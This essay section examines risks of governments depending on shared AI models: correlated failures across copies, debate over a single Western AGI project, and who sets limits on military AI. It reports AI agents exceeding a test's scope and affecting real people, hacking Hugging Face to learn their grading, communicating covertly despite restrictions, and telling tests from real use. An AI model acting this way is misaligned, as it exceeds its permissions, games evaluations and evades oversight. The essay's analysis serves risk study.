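Christiano also thinks the situation would become hard to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees" and said that "the ship has sailed" by then. In this scenario, the collective system would be much more powerful than its human owners and could stop them from undoing the change. This resembles supplier lock-in, except that a locked-in department can still leave if it pays enough.

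#### Whether copies would act together

Copies of one model can behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a task that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

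That is a rate of 21%. If five copies in five departments each misbehaved independently at that rate, the chance of all five misbehaving would be about 0.04%, but the chance of at least one misbehaving would be 69%. The rate comes from an unusual test, so it should not be expected in ordinary government work, such as in a tax office. The test does show that a flaw in a shared model need not appear in every copy at once. The danger is greater if something triggers all the copies together, such as the same instruction or a message they pass to one another.

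AI agents have already acted together in large numbers. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an evaluation in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In other tests, OpenAI agents used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as a crisis of alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity. Either way, a government whose departments all ran such agents could not treat each department's agent as a separate risk.

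Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related distinction between "pervasive" misalignment and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations. The company considers severe pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed "very unlikely", but it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind. As with a shared supplier, the rarer event is harder to contain. Adding more safeguards would help less if they could all fail for the same reason, as Dung and Mai point out about alignment methods.

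#### How large the risk is now

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

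The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though METR says Anthropic did neither.

A risk that is low because capabilities are limited will not stay low if those capabilities grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the company's July models, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI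 research were also getting harder to measure.

The evidence on shared suppliers supports only the claim that a failure could spread widely. One fault or change at a supplier can affect every customer, and a model from another company may share the flaw. But records of outages cannot show how likely it is that a misaligned model would keep running and do harm, because in an outage the service stops. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring that likelihood. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

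### The case for fewer developers

Despite these dangers, having more AI developers isn't necessarily safer. If one badly made system could cause a disaster everywhere, each extra developer adds another chance that someone will build one. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one developer and about 23% with five.

This reverses the lesson usually drawn from the five public services. Independent suppliers made it very unlikely that all five would fail, but raised the chance of at least one failure from 2% to 9.6%. A government should want independence if it mainly fears losing everything at once, but fewer places where a failure can start if any single failure is bad enough.

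The calculation has weak points. Developers use similar methods, so their failures are probably correlated, which would bring the figure for five developers below 23%. A careful developer's AI might also help defend against a careless one's. And a single developer with no rivals to criticise it might take more risks, which would raise its own figure above 5%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the most extreme version, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do. It gives three main reasons why a single project might be safer.

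The project would probably be easier to secure. Attackers would have fewer security systems to probe, and the project could use the best protection the US government has. This would make it harder for criminals or hostile states to steal a dangerous model.

Concentrating AI development in a single Western project would remove the race between Western companies. A developer that isn't afraid of losing to a rival can spend more on safety, and can pause when its systems reach a dangerous level.

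Putting all the West's computing power in one place might also lengthen the American lead over China. A country with a longer lead can slow down later with less risk of losing it.

Inspection could also be easier with fewer developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that assessed the risk from AI agents inside four leading developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) over one month. Inspecting 50 developers this way would take far more people. But having few developers doesn't make their models easier to understand. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a thorough inspection could miss a dangerous ability.

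Forethought finds an objection to each of its reasons for a single project. A single project would attract more serious attacks, and might attract them earlier. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Governments could restrain a race between companies by regulating them, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. China might respond to a merger by speeding up. If the American lead is closer to two months than eight, there may be little time to slow down whether or not the projects merge.

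Its greatest concern is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no Western rivals with the skill to expose wrongdoing, and it would work so closely with the US government that neither would be much of a check on the other. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse ones. Officials could write rules to limit the project, but whoever controlled it might later drop them, while a change in policy wouldn't remove a competitor.

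Forethought's best guess is that one project would be worse overall, but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident of the opposite either. Hadshar and Davidson, two of the people who made the coup argument, also wrote this paper, so its concern about power isn't independent support for that argument. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) has since explored another option, in which several governments would develop AGI together.

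Experience with shared suppliers is most useful for understanding security, which concentration can both weaken and strengthen. A single target attracts attackers, but after the 2023 email theft Microsoft could disable the stolen key for all its customers at once. This experience is almost no help in understanding how countries race to develop AI, because cloud companies competing for government contracts aren't deciding whether to pause dangerous research.

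Even if having fewer developers were safer, that would not be a reason for every department to use the same model. A government could have two or three closely inspected developers and still give its departments different main and backup models. With only one developer, it would not have that option, and a fault, theft or change of policy at that developer could affect every service that used AI.

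### Who sets the limits on government AI

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance raised the question of how much power a private company should have over military policy, which better engineering cannot settle. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objected that the military's rules and policies could not be "in the hands of one private company".

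His objection is strong. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can restrain it, but the public has no comparable power over a company's executives. A supplier may also change its limits when its owners or commercial interests change. As more of the military's work runs on one model, the supplier's terms of use come closer to being national policy that no legislature voted on.

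Supporters of such limits reply that they are a check on the state. Watching a whole population used to require thousands of analysts, some of whom might have refused or disclosed the surveillance. If AI lets a handful of people do the work, limits on the model replace some of the restraint those analysts provided. Being able to ban certain uses also gives a company much less power than being able to direct what the government does. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, but it could not order the Pentagon to do anything.

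The check is fragile, though, because the government can switch suppliers. The Pentagon made deals with other AI companies, and those deals appear to give it more control over how it uses their models, much as it turned to Palantir after Google left Project Maven. One company's limits constrain the government only if that company is hard to replace. But Michael has most reason to worry about companies that are hard to replace, and Davidson and colleagues count the leaders of AI companies among the people who might try to seize power.

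The evidence on shared suppliers supports Michael's concern about reach, since civilian agencies lost access to Claude because of the dispute, although the president's order extended the dispute to them. How far such disputes spread doesn't determine who should set the limits.

A law that applied to every supplier would avoid much of the problem. The Pentagon could not escape it by changing companies, and no executive could alter it. It would need a legislature willing to pass it and inspectors able to see how the military uses its systems.

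Toh and Mullins propose rebuilding the government's own ability to develop and oversee parts of its AI, starting with the data systems that feed military models. They accept that this would cost more at first, and they would still have the government buy commercial technology where it helps. The military would then depend less on any one company and could better judge suppliers' products. It could also more easily disregard a supplier's refusal, which would leave more of the responsibility for restraining the military to Congress and the courts.
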